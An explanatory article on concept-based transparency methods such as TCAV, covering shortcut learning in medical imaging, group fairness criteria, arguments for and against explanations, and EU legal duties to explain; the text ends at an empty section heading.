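# Fairness and safety benefits claimed for concept-based transparency in deep learning

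## Spurious features, bias and concepts: the basic ideas

Concept-based transparency is a family of methods for describing what a deep neural network relies on in terms people already use, such as "striped", "hospital tag" or "female". It belongs to explainable artificial intelligence, the field that studies how to make machine-learning models understandable. In *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023) argue that such descriptions help users detect biases in a model and improve it. A network can score well on a test by relying on something unrelated to its task and then fail in a new setting, which is a safety problem when people depend on its answers. It can also let a person's sex or race, or something that stands in for them, affect a decision that should not depend on them, which is a fairness problem.

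### Classifiers and how developers test them

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to a class. For an X-ray of a knee, it might compute a score for "arthritis" and report the disease if the score passes a threshold. A deep network computes the score in stages called layers. The first layer takes the brightness of every pixel, multiplies these numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function. The next layer does the same with the first layer's output. The list of numbers a layer produces for one input is called the layer's activations. Nobody decides in advance what each activation should stand for, and there are far too many weights to read through. The chest X-ray network in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) had 6,963,081 adjustable numbers.

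During training, an algorithm compares the network's scores with the correct labels and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It finds that direction from the gradient, which measures how much an output changes when each number that feeds into it changes slightly. The same calculation works on a trained network. If raising one activation by 0.01 raises the arthritis score by 0.03, the gradient of the score with respect to that activation is 3. Several explanation methods start from these gradients.

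Developers then measure the network on a held-out test set of labelled examples that were not used in training. Zech and colleagues used 70% of the patients from two hospital systems for training, 10% for choosing the training settings and 20% for testing. A network that had only memorised its training images would do badly on the test group. But a random split also gives the test images the same regular patterns as the training images, including patterns with no medical meaning.

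### Spurious features

A spurious feature, or shortcut, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) define the term similarly in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, and add that judging a feature to be spurious ultimately requires expertise in the subject. They imagine an engineer who receives a network that detects knee arthritis from the hospital tag on the X-ray.

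An invented example shows how such a network could pass its test. Suppose the test set contains 1,000 knee X-rays, half from a hospital that stamps a tag on every image and half from one that uses no tag. Arthritis appears in 450 of the 500 tagged images and 50 of the 500 untagged ones. A model that responds only to the tag predicts arthritis for every tagged image and no arthritis for every other, so it is right 450 times in each half and scores 90%. At a new hospital with no tags, where half the patients have arthritis, the same model scores 50% and misses every patient who has the disease. A competing model that responds to the joint itself and is right 88% of the time at every hospital would be far better there, but a developer who went by the original test score would discard it because it scored two points lower.

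Testing on more images from the same two hospitals would not show which rule a network has learned. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons in pictures where the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the positions changed. Shape, location and the number of white pixels would each have sorted the original pictures correctly, so tests on pictures with the same arrangement cannot show which of these rules a network uses. Geirhos and colleagues add that even very large datasets contain many such regularities.

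The tag example has a close counterpart in practice. Zech and colleagues pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of images showed pneumonia, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with the disease above a random one without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on the pooled images reached 0.931 on held-out images from the same two sources but only 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana. It scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, because knowing the hospital doesn't help to rank images that all come from the same one.

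The Indiana set held only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figure is imprecise, but a controlled version of the experiment supports the same conclusion. Zech and colleagues drew samples that differed only in how pneumonia was split between Mount Sinai and the NIH. When the two rates were equal, the network scored 0.739 on its own test set and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. Another network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify its source, so cropping out the token would probably not have removed the shortcut.

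Researchers have documented other cases in medical imaging:

- A network for detecting hip fractures relied on the type of scanner, a result that Adebayo and colleagues credit to Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*.
- A model for telling moles from melanomas rated several harmless moles as more suspicious when there were markings on the skin beside them, according to earlier work cited in *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*.
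- Networks for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied partly on the markers that show which side of the body is which, and lost half their predictive performance on outside data, as DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found.

### Sensitive attributes, proxies and group fairness

Testing at a new hospital does not catch every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, both at the hospitals that supplied their training data and at others. If men and women had COVID-19 at different rates everywhere, a model could use sex to help predict the disease, and its score would not drop at new hospitals.

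Sex, like race, is also a sensitive attribute, a personal characteristic on which decisions should not improperly depend. According to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), studies have documented sex, age or race acting as unintended predictors of clinical labels in chest X-rays, mammograms, photographs of the retina and brain scans. The RSNA Daily Bulletin, a radiology conference newspaper, reported on models for knee osteoarthritis that were accurate but showed biases by sex and, to a lesser extent, race.

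Deleting the sensitive attribute from the data seldom solves the problem, because other features, called proxies, carry the same information. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, give the example of the languages spoken at home, which may reveal ethnic origin almost perfectly. A proxy is not necessarily spurious, because spuriousness depends on a feature's connection to the task rather than on what it reveals about the person. Income, for example, can be a proxy for race and still bear directly on whether someone will repay a loan. The hospital tag is spurious for arthritis whoever the patients are, and it is also a proxy if the two hospitals serve different populations.

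Researchers usually measure unfairness between groups by comparing a model's decisions. Demographic parity requires the model to give the favourable decision at the same rate in each group. Equalised odds requires equal rates among people with the same true outcome. For a loan, people who would repay must have the same chance of approval in both groups, and people who would default must also have the same chance in both groups. If D = 1 is the favourable decision, G is the group and Y is the true outcome, demographic parity is P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b), and equalised odds is P(D = 1 | G = a, Y = y) = P(D = 1 | G = b, Y = y) for both values of y.

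Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans. In group A, 60 would repay, and in group B, 30 would. Two lenders decide as follows.

| | Lender 1 | Lender 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A | 45 of 100 | 52 of 100 |
| Approved in group B | 45 of 100 | 31 of 100 |
| Approved among those who would repay, A | 45 of 60 (75%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Approved among those who would repay, B | 30 of 30 (100%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
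| Approved among those who would default, A | 0 of 40 (0%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Approved among those who would default, B | 15 of 70 (21%) | 7 of 70 (10%) |

Lender 1 satisfies demographic parity but violates equalised odds, because it turns away 15 people in group A who would have repaid and approves 15 in group B who will default. The reverse is true of Lender 2, which satisfies only equalised odds. Hardt and colleagues prefer equalised odds, partly because a perfectly accurate model always satisfies it. Such a model would violate demographic parity here, because it would approve 60 people in one group and 30 in the other.

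Both measures use only the decision, the true outcome and the group. Hardt and colleagues call them "oblivious" because they ignore the features behind the decision. One lender might score each applicant by adding a number for the applicant's group to a number for their financial record. Another might use only the applicant's wealth, which differs between the groups on average and alone determines the chance of repayment. The first method looks like profiling and the second does not, at least not directly. Hardt and colleagues also prove that the two methods can be impossible to tell apart using only decisions, outcomes and groups.

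To see why, let the group G and the outcome Y each be +1 or −1, and let the odds of repayment in group G be e^(2G). Let the financial record X equal Y plus standard normal noise. Observing X multiplies the odds of repayment by e^(2X), so the combined odds are e^(2(G + X)). These depend only on the sum G + X, which is the profiling lender's score. Once that score is known, the group adds no information about repayment, and the same is true of wealth in the other case. If wealth also has the same distribution within each group as G + X, then score, outcome and group have the same joint distribution for both lenders, so any test based only on those three quantities must give both lenders the same result.

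Hardt and colleagues deliberately kept to oblivious measures because outsiders often have only the scores, and because going further requires subjective interpretation or causal assumptions. But they point out that even with a complete table of the features, no one could tell the two lenders apart without attaching meaning to those features. Concept-based methods try to supply that meaning.

### Concepts and explanations

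A concept is a property that a person can name and recognise, such as "striped", "wearing a necktie" or "narrowed joint space", when it serves as a unit of explanation. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) similarly defines a concept as a high-level attribute of the data whose meaning is set by a human. *Interpreto* (2025), which presents a software library for explaining language models, describes concepts as interpretable features "used by the model". That wording presupposes that the model uses the property, but an investigator often has to find out whether it does. Poeta and colleagues also count as concepts the clusters of similar inputs that a network forms without human labels. A person has to inspect and name such a cluster before it can serve as a concept in the narrower sense.

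The saliency map, the older and more familiar kind of explanation for images, shows how much each pixel is estimated to have influenced a prediction. *RoentMod*, a study of shortcuts in chest X-ray models, explains that this estimate is typically the gradient of the prediction with respect to the pixel's value. Saliency maps work well when a shortcut occupies a visible spot. DeGrave and colleagues used them to notice the side markers, then confirmed the finding by swapping markers between images and observing that the predicted odds of COVID-19 changed.

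A saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, whereas a concept explanation describes which features did. If the map of a knee X-ray highlights the tag, this difference hardly matters. If it highlights the joint, the model may have responded to a narrowed joint space or to the contrast setting of a particular scanner, and the map would look much the same. *Mask of Truth*, which tested models with parts of the image covered, raises this problem for photographs of the retina, where a model could use the correct region but the wrong feature. Some features have no location. Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025), in *SpurBreast*, examined more than 100 characteristics of breast MRI scans and identified the strength of the scanner's magnet as one of two dominant spurious signals. Magnet strength affects the entire image, so a map has no particular spot to highlight. A concept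 explanation can name it if someone has thought of it or has a method for discovering it.

Concepts can be introduced before or after training. Post-hoc explanations, such as saliency maps, are computed for a finished model without changing it. To test the knee model for the tag, an investigator would assemble an auditing dataset of held-out X-rays labelled as having the tag or not, compare the activations they produce, and check whether the arthritis score responds to the difference. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, note that common methods of this type apply to any trained model and any concept with enough labelled examples, and need neither retraining nor the original training data.

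The alternative is to build the concepts into the model. A developer might train a network to predict "narrowed joint space" and "bone spurs" from the X-ray, and then to compute its answer from those predictions alone. The main attraction is that the explanation is then part of the calculation, though Poeta and colleagues call such models transparent only "to some extent". The developer has to choose this design before training, and usually needs concept labels for the training images or some automatic substitute for them. A post-hoc test can be run years later, on a model somebody else built, but it does not change the model. If the knee model relies on the tag, it will still do so after the test detects this.

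## The argument that safety and fairness evaluation needs explanations

A developer who knows about the hospital tag can remove it, or test the knee model on images without it. A shortcut or bias that nobody has thought of is harder to deal with, and the main argument for explanations starts from this problem. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives an influential statement of the argument and defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. The argument covers explanations in general, so a version about concepts needs additional premises.

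### The incompleteness argument

The argument has four premises:

1. People cannot fully write down some of their goals for a machine-learning system, such as safety and non-discrimination, as quantities to measure or optimise.
2. In safety, nobody can list in advance every situation in which a complex system may fail.
3. In fairness, people's idea of what is fair may be too abstract to encode in the system, and nobody foresees every bias.
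4. An explanation of how the system reaches its outputs makes such gaps visible, because a person can then judge whether the reasoning is sound.

If all four are true, explanations help people evaluate safety and fairness where tests and formal measures fall short.

On safety, Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that testers may be unable to try every possible input and may fail to flag every undesirable output. Even a picture of 10 by 10 pixels, each black or white, has 2^100 versions, about 1.3 × 10^30. Testers can only take a sample, which reflects the situations they thought of or happened to collect. The 1,000 X-rays in the knee example came from two hospitals and did not represent a third hospital.

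Doshi-Velez and Kim describe someone who wants a "fair" classifier for loan approval but cannot fully specify what fairness requires. A bank could build in protection for particular groups and still miss a bias it had not considered. They also mention word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. Developers did not intend the gender bias in these embeddings, and it became apparent only afterwards. A goal can also leave out a practical concern. A clinical system might optimise cholesterol control without considering how likely patients are to keep to the treatment.

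Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument that explanations can fill these gaps assumes, mostly implicitly, that people can recognise a bad reason more easily than they can list all the bad reasons in advance. This is plausible for the hospital tag. An engineer might never think to check for it, but any radiologist who learned that the model responds to it would see the problem. The assumption is less plausible for a relevant proxy, such as income in a lending model, because a person who learns that the model uses it still has to work out whether that is acceptable.

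The conclusion is also weaker than some later uses of the argument suggest. Doshi-Velez and Kim present explanation as one way among others to reveal the effects of such gaps. Developers can also test at more hospitals, study how the training data came about, or monitor a system in use. The four premises show that tests written in advance are not enough, but they do not show that only an explanation can help.

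### Incompleteness and measurable uncertainty

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. Someone who combines several estimates of a missile's position may be unsure where it is, but can calculate how unsure and reason rigorously with the result. In machine learning, a small dataset or a limited sensor creates this kind of measurable uncertainty. Incompleteness occurs when the statement of the problem leaves out something that matters, which produces an error of unknown size.

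The knee model that responded only to the tag scored 90% on its 1,000 test images. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 88.1% to 91.9%. With 100,000 images from the same two hospitals, the interval would shrink to about 89.8% to 90.2%. Both intervals are far above the 50% that the model scored at the hospital without tags, because they are valid only if future patients resemble the test patients.

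Doshi-Velez and Kim also say that explanations are unnecessary when unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or when a problem is so well studied and a system so thoroughly validated in real use that people trust its decisions even though it is imperfect. Their examples of systems that run without explanations are ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. A failure in collision avoidance could kill people, so only the second case can apply to it. Ad servers are a more doubtful example, because a server that chooses who sees job advertisements can affect people's prospects, and years of good click rates would not show that it treats them fairly.

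### What the concept-based version adds

Doshi-Velez and Kim call the basic units of an explanation "cognitive chunks". These might be raw features, such as pixels, or features that mean something to the expert who reads the explanation. Concept-based methods use the meaningful kind, because a doctor can judge whether "hospital tag" is a good ground for a diagnosis but cannot judge a list of activations. For this to improve an evaluation, three more premises have to be true:

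5. The explanation is faithful, which means that it matches what the model computes.
6. The people who read it understand what the concepts mean and what the explanation claims about them.
7. They can act on what they learn, for instance by correcting the model, restricting its use or refusing to deploy it.

An unfaithful explanation of the knee model might list "narrowed joint space" when the score depends on the tag. That could be worse than no explanation, because a hospital might trust it and skip the tests that would have exposed the fault. A faithful explanation can also fail, for example if it lists "high contrast" and the doctor doesn't know that only one hospital's scanner produces high-contrast images. Or the hospital might understand the problem but have no access to the model's weights and no other product to buy.

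Naming concepts also weakens the argument about unforeseen faults. Unless a method discovers the concepts itself, people who test a model's reasons still work from a list drawn up in advance, as they do when they test its results.

Doshi-Velez and Kim propose experiments to test whether people can understand and use explanations. Researchers can show someone an explanation and an input, then ask them to predict the model's output or say what would have to change for the output to be different. To test whether an explanation is useful, researchers can measure whether it helps experts identify more errors or discriminate less in their real task. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard success at the real task as strong evidence. Mathematical scores of explanation quality cost less because they need no human subjects, but they are most appropriate after human experiments have validated the type of model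 they apply to. Faithfulness needs separate tests, because people can find an explanation clear and convincing even when it misdescribes the model.

### Measuring fairness without explanations

An auditor can measure demographic parity and equalised odds without explaining the model. Checking whether a lender approves the same share of two groups, for example, only requires counting. Doshi-Velez and Kim concede that researchers in fairness and privacy formalised their criteria and that rigorous research followed without the need for interpretability. In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) raise the same point against the claim that fairness always depends on explanation, and cite work arguing that fairness audits do not require explanations.

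The defence of this argument is that an auditor can compare outcomes only for groups and criteria that somebody has chosen. Suppose 100 men and 100 women from each of two ethnic groups apply for loans. The lender approves 60 men and 40 women in group A, and 40 men and 60 women in group B. An auditor who checks only by sex or by ethnicity finds a 50% approval rate for every group. Yet within group A, the lender approved 60% of men and only 40% of women. The auditor could also check combinations of characteristics, but ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations. Even 10,000 applicants would average fewer than ten per combination.

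An explanation would not necessarily expose this lender. A test for the concept "female", averaged over all applicants, might show no effect because the effects in the two groups cancel out. Once an auditor suspects the combination, counting is the better way to confirm it. But an explanation can give an auditor a reason to check something they had not considered. It can also distinguish between models that outcome statistics cannot tell apart, such as the profiling lender and the wealth-based lender described by Hardt and colleagues. Auditors don't need explanations to measure fairness by a criterion they have already chosen, but explanations may help them choose what to measure.

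### Relying on validated performance

The philosopher Alex John London questions the demand for explanations in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. London concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation where knowledge of causes is patchy. If hospitals chose interpretable models over more accurate ones, some patients would suffer missed diagnoses or unnecessary tests.

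London wants regulators to restrict each system to specific tasks for which it has proved accurate and reliable. Developers would have to test it on several datasets that reflect the diversity of real settings, compare it with standard care in prospective trials, and keep auditing it afterwards. His position is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's exemption for thoroughly validated systems, so the two sides differ mainly over how often anyone can validate a system that thoroughly.

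The evidence on chest X-rays supports both views. Zech and colleagues found their network's weakness by testing it on data from a third hospital system, without needing an explanation. But testing at new sites would not necessarily reveal that a model relied on a patient's sex. An auditor would have to compare results for men and women, and this kind of comparison is harder for an attribute that nobody recorded.

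A neural network for predicting death from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than the general population, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. Rich Caruana and colleagues therefore preferred less accurate but more transparent models, in which they could adjust the weight given to asthma. London replies that the network's ranking was correct for patients who receive standard care, and that the error would be to use it for a different task, such as deciding who needs intensive care.

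He is right about the ranking, but some insight into the model is still necessary. Further tests on patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed its predictions, because those patients with asthma also received intensive care. To see that the score was unsuitable for allocating care, someone had to notice what the model had learned about asthma, or know the data well enough to suspect it.

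Other writers on medicine take intermediate positions. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* treats opacity as a problem to the extent that it may prevent a model from working in new settings or worsen the decisions clinicians and machines make together. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of arguments on both sides, concludes that there is a compelling case against autonomous black boxes, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

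Maya Krishnan's objection also applies outside medicine. In *Against Interpretability*, summarised by Pedeferri (2021), she argues that "interpretability" has no clear meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it for the sake of something else, such as preventing discrimination. They can often pursue that aim more directly, for instance by examining the training data and the results. Doshi-Velez and Kim partly agree about the term, complaining that much research relies on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it". A concept-based claim can be more definite, because it names a property and a test for it. Krishnan's point about aims is harder to answer, and it holds wherever a direct measure exists. The incompleteness argument concerns the remaining cases, in which nobody knows what to measure.

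### Building interpretable models instead

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, wants people to be able to understand the models used for high-stakes decisions, but she objects to explaining a black-box model after training. According to Deck and colleagues' summary of her 2019 argument, explanations that ignore a model's internal structure are fundamentally unfaithful to it and do not reveal how it reaches its decisions. She recommends models that people can interpret directly, such as a short list of if-then rules.

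Her objection is clearest for a surrogate, a simple model that imitates a complex one. If the surrogate always gave the same answer for the same reasons, nobody would need the complex model. Otherwise, some of its explanations must be wrong. A surrogate that agrees with a lending model on 95% of 10,000 applications gives a different decision on 500 of them. It may also misrepresent the reasons for the other 9,500 decisions, because a rule about postcodes can reproduce decisions that the original model based on race.

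Dishonest developers can make unfair models produce innocent-looking explanations, a practice known as fairwashing. The popular explanation methods LIME and SHAP estimate how important each input feature is by observing how a model responds when the inputs change. Deck and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers demonstrated fairwashing. Dimanov and colleagues, for example, showed that a developer can lower the apparent importance of sensitive attributes while making outcomes more unequal between groups.

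One reply to Rudin is that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the whole model. For example, the claim that a network responds to side markers in chest X-rays is narrow enough to check, and DeGrave and colleagues checked it by swapping the markers. Many concept-based methods also use a network's activations and gradients, not just its outputs, so the evidence against LIME and SHAP does not automatically apply to them. These methods still need their own faithfulness tests.

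Rudin's advice is also of limited use to an auditor assessing a model that a hospital already uses. A developer can write readable rules about age and income, but an X-ray consists of pixels, and it usually takes another network to turn them into properties such as "bone spurs" that a readable rule can use. A network that must decide through named concepts comes closest to what she recommends, but the numbers it computes for those concepts may carry information that their names do not describe.

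### Seven claims about explanation and fairness

Deck and colleagues reviewed how researchers have argued that explanations benefit fairness. They searched the Scopus database and a preprint server for work since 2016 that combined terms for explanation, fairness and AI. By September 2022 the search had found 1,003 records, which they narrowed to 122 articles. They then added articles that cited these or were cited by them, for a total of 175. They extracted the explicit claims, recorded the kind of evidence behind each one, and grouped the claims into seven types.

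| Claim | Main criticisms by Deck and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Explanations help achieve fairness in general | Notions of fairness conflict. Outcome statistics can show that a model meets a formal criterion without any explanation, and people may still consider a transparent model unfair. |
| Explanations let people report on formal fairness | Low reliance on a sensitive attribute is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal group outcomes, because of proxies and different base rates. Developers can also manipulate explanations. |
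| Explanations let people analyse the sources of unfairness | The analysis depends on a chosen definition of fairness, and sometimes on strong causal assumptions. |
| Explanations let people reduce unfairness | Suppressing information about groups can increase bias if a feature predicts the outcome differently in each group. |
| Explanations inform people's judgement of fairness | Providers have an incentive to choose explanations that reveal little. Even accurate explanations can mislead people who cannot understand them. |
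| Explanations improve people's perceptions of fairness | People's perceptions depend largely on whether the outcome favours them. Explanations can increase trust even when the scenario presents the model as unfair. |
| Explanations let people apply their own ideas of fairness | Popular methods may not give people relevant cues, and people who receive explanations often rely on AI too much or too little. |

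The first of three recurring criticisms is that many of the claims are vague or simplistic. Deck and colleagues quote Leslie's 2019 statement that understanding the inner workings of these systems is "a precondition for ensuring their safety and fairness", and ask why someone who cares only about fair outcomes would need that understanding.

Second, many claims lack normative grounding. Researchers treat a model's use of a sensitive attribute as unfair without explaining why it is wrong. Deck and colleagues give the example of standardised tests that colleges use to predict success. Students with more money can pay for training and retake the test, so the same score may not predict the same success in every demographic group. A model that takes the group into account might then be fairer than one that ignores it.

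The third criticism is that some claims exceed what the methods can do. LIME and SHAP can indicate whether a model uses a sensitive attribute, but this doesn't reliably show whether its outcomes are equal. Deck and colleagues also suggest that explanations should aim to help people see fair systems as fair and unfair ones as unfair, rather than make everyone view a system more favourably. The latter could stop people from noticing that a system treats them unfairly.

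The survey shows that many of the arguments are weak, but it doesn't show that explanations have no benefits. It covers claims made up to 2022, and much of its criticism concerns importance scores for input features rather than concepts. Deck and colleagues also accept that explanations sometimes seem suited to helping people consider whether a model's features are legitimate, the main use advocates of concept-based methods have in mind.

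"A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI" lists four things that researchers should specify: the method, the kind of fairness, how the method contributes to it, and who benefits. Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument does not meet that standard, since it covers explanations of every kind and deliberately leaves open what fairness means. A developer could make a more exact claim about concepts, for example that testing a hiring model for the concept "female" will help an auditor find out whether the model responds to an applicant's apparent sex. That claim concerns the fairness of the process, and the auditor would still have to measure the outcomes.

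### Legal duties to explain

Doshi-Velez and Kim thought the matter urgent partly because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, was about to introduce a "right to explanation" for some automated decisions. The EU's highest court has since clarified what the GDPR requires, in a case where an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

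*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises the ruling in Case C-203/22. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Telling the customer how much different data would have changed the result could be appropriate, but handing over an algorithm is not enough. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

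The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, but not one based on concepts. Credit assessments typically use data that already have names, such as income or past debts. A company could explain, without looking for concepts inside a network, that a higher income would have led to approval.

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of systems classified as high-risk must make them transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). When a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, the person affected can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). This right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person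 considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. BEUC, a consumer organisation, supports the right in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) on the grounds that people who don't know why a decision went against them cannot tell whether it was fair, or challenge it.

As of December 2026, Article 13 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the previous dates as 2 August 2026 for Annex III and 2 August 2027 for Annex I.

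How Article 86 applies is less clear. The Omnibus did not postpone it, so it follows the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems in Annex III, which excludes medical devices that are high-risk only under Annex I. The rules for classifying systems as high-risk also do not apply until December 2027, so someone refused a loan today may be unable to use the right to an explanation in practice. Even after that date, the Act will generally not cover high-risk systems that were already on the market unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

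Neither Article 13 nor Article 86 mentions concepts, and the law does not prescribe any method of explanation. A deployer might still choose to explain a decision based on an image in terms of concepts, because a list of influential pixels would hardly be a clear and meaningful explanation.

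## Testing a trained network for a named concept

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) is the best-known way to test whether a trained network responds to a concept an investigator has named. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues designed it for people with little machine-learning expertise (*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, 2017). But the test requires the network's activations and gradients, which a company may refuse to give an outside auditor.

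### From example pictures to a score

Suppose someone wants to know whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" class. The test has six steps:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one chosen layer.
3. Train a linear probe, a simple linear classifier, to separate the two sets of activations.
4. Take the vector perpendicular to the probe's boundary, pointing to the striped side, and scale it to length 1. This is the concept activation vector (CAV).
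5. For each zebra picture, calculate how the zebra score changes when the activations move a tiny distance along the CAV.
6. Count the share of zebra pictures for which the score rises. This is the TCAV score.

The probe computes w · a + b from a list of activations a, and predicts "striped" when the result is above zero. A step along the boundary leaves the result unchanged, so the weights w are perpendicular to the boundary. The CAV is w scaled to length 1, or v = w / |w|.

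Let f(x) be the activations for picture x, and let h be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the zebra score. Step 5 computes the directional derivative

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v.

The second equality holds because a step of length ε changes each activation by ε times the matching entry of v. Each change moves the score by that amount times the gradient for that activation. Adding these effects and dividing by ε gives the dot product. S is a single number for the whole picture and concept, whereas a saliency map uses a similar derivative for every pixel.

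Take a layer with only two activations, and a probe whose boundary is 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂ = 5. The CAV is (0.6, 0.8), which already has length 1. Four zebra pictures give these results:

| Picture | Gradient of the zebra score | Directional derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6 |
| 2 | (0.5, −1) | 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.5 |
| 3 | (0, 2) | 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | −0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 |

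Three of the four derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

The score ignores the size of the derivatives. If they were 0.006, −50, 0.016 and 0.002, the score would still be 0.75, even though the average derivative would fall from 0.475 to about −12.5. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could account for size, but they chose the share of positive derivatives because it is easy to interpret.

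Schnoor, Said and colleagues (*α-TCAV*, 2026) object that the score also treats a derivative of zero like a negative one, and that tiny errors in the CAV can flip the result for any picture whose derivative is near zero. They replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve, Φ(αS), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α sets the steepness. A derivative near zero then counts as about one half. With α = 1, chosen here only for illustration, the four pictures in the table score 0.64 and the altered set scores 0.38.

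The derivative also describes the network's response to only a very small step, and that response may bend or level off as more of a concept appears. To reduce this problem, Obadic, Levering and colleagues (2024) combined gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Their paper, *Contrastive Pretraining for Visual Concept Explanations of Socioeconomic Outcomes*, tested models that estimate income and liveability from aerial images.

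### Repeated runs and relative CAVs

Any two sets of pictures produce a CAV, even if both are random. When a layer has more activations than there are pictures, a linear boundary can usually separate the sets perfectly, and the resulting direction may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues train the probe many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random pictures each time, because a meaningful concept should give consistent scores across runs.

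They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value they expect from a meaningless direction. They apply a Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses, which lowers a significance threshold of 0.05 to 0.025. In one layer, the concept "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed this test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important for zebras.

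A small effect can pass the test. If 500 runs average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.10, then t = 0.02 / (0.10 / √500), or about 4.5, which is highly significant. Yet in the average run the concept raises the class score for only 52% of the pictures. Only the random pictures change between runs, so the test cannot detect a poor choice of concept pictures.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that the same concept can score 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. They prove, under mild assumptions, that the variance of a CAV shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. The TCAV score may still be unstable, because inputs with a derivative of zero can keep switching between counting as positive and negative. Averaging over more runs reduces this variation.

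Recent evidence on reliability is mixed. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained 16 networks, each to detect one known clinical feature, and TCAV recovered the right feature for 11 of them. Networks that shared a design but started training from different random numbers had only weakly similar concept profiles (average correlation 0.32).

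Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have overlapping CAVs. An investigator can compare them by training the probe to separate one concept from the other, which gives a relative CAV. Kim and colleagues compared several textures by separating each one from all the others. A relative CAV for "female" against "male" points from the pictures of men toward the pictures of women. A positive derivative in that direction could mean that features common in the women's pictures raise the class score, or that features common in the men's pictures lower it.

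### What the first tests found

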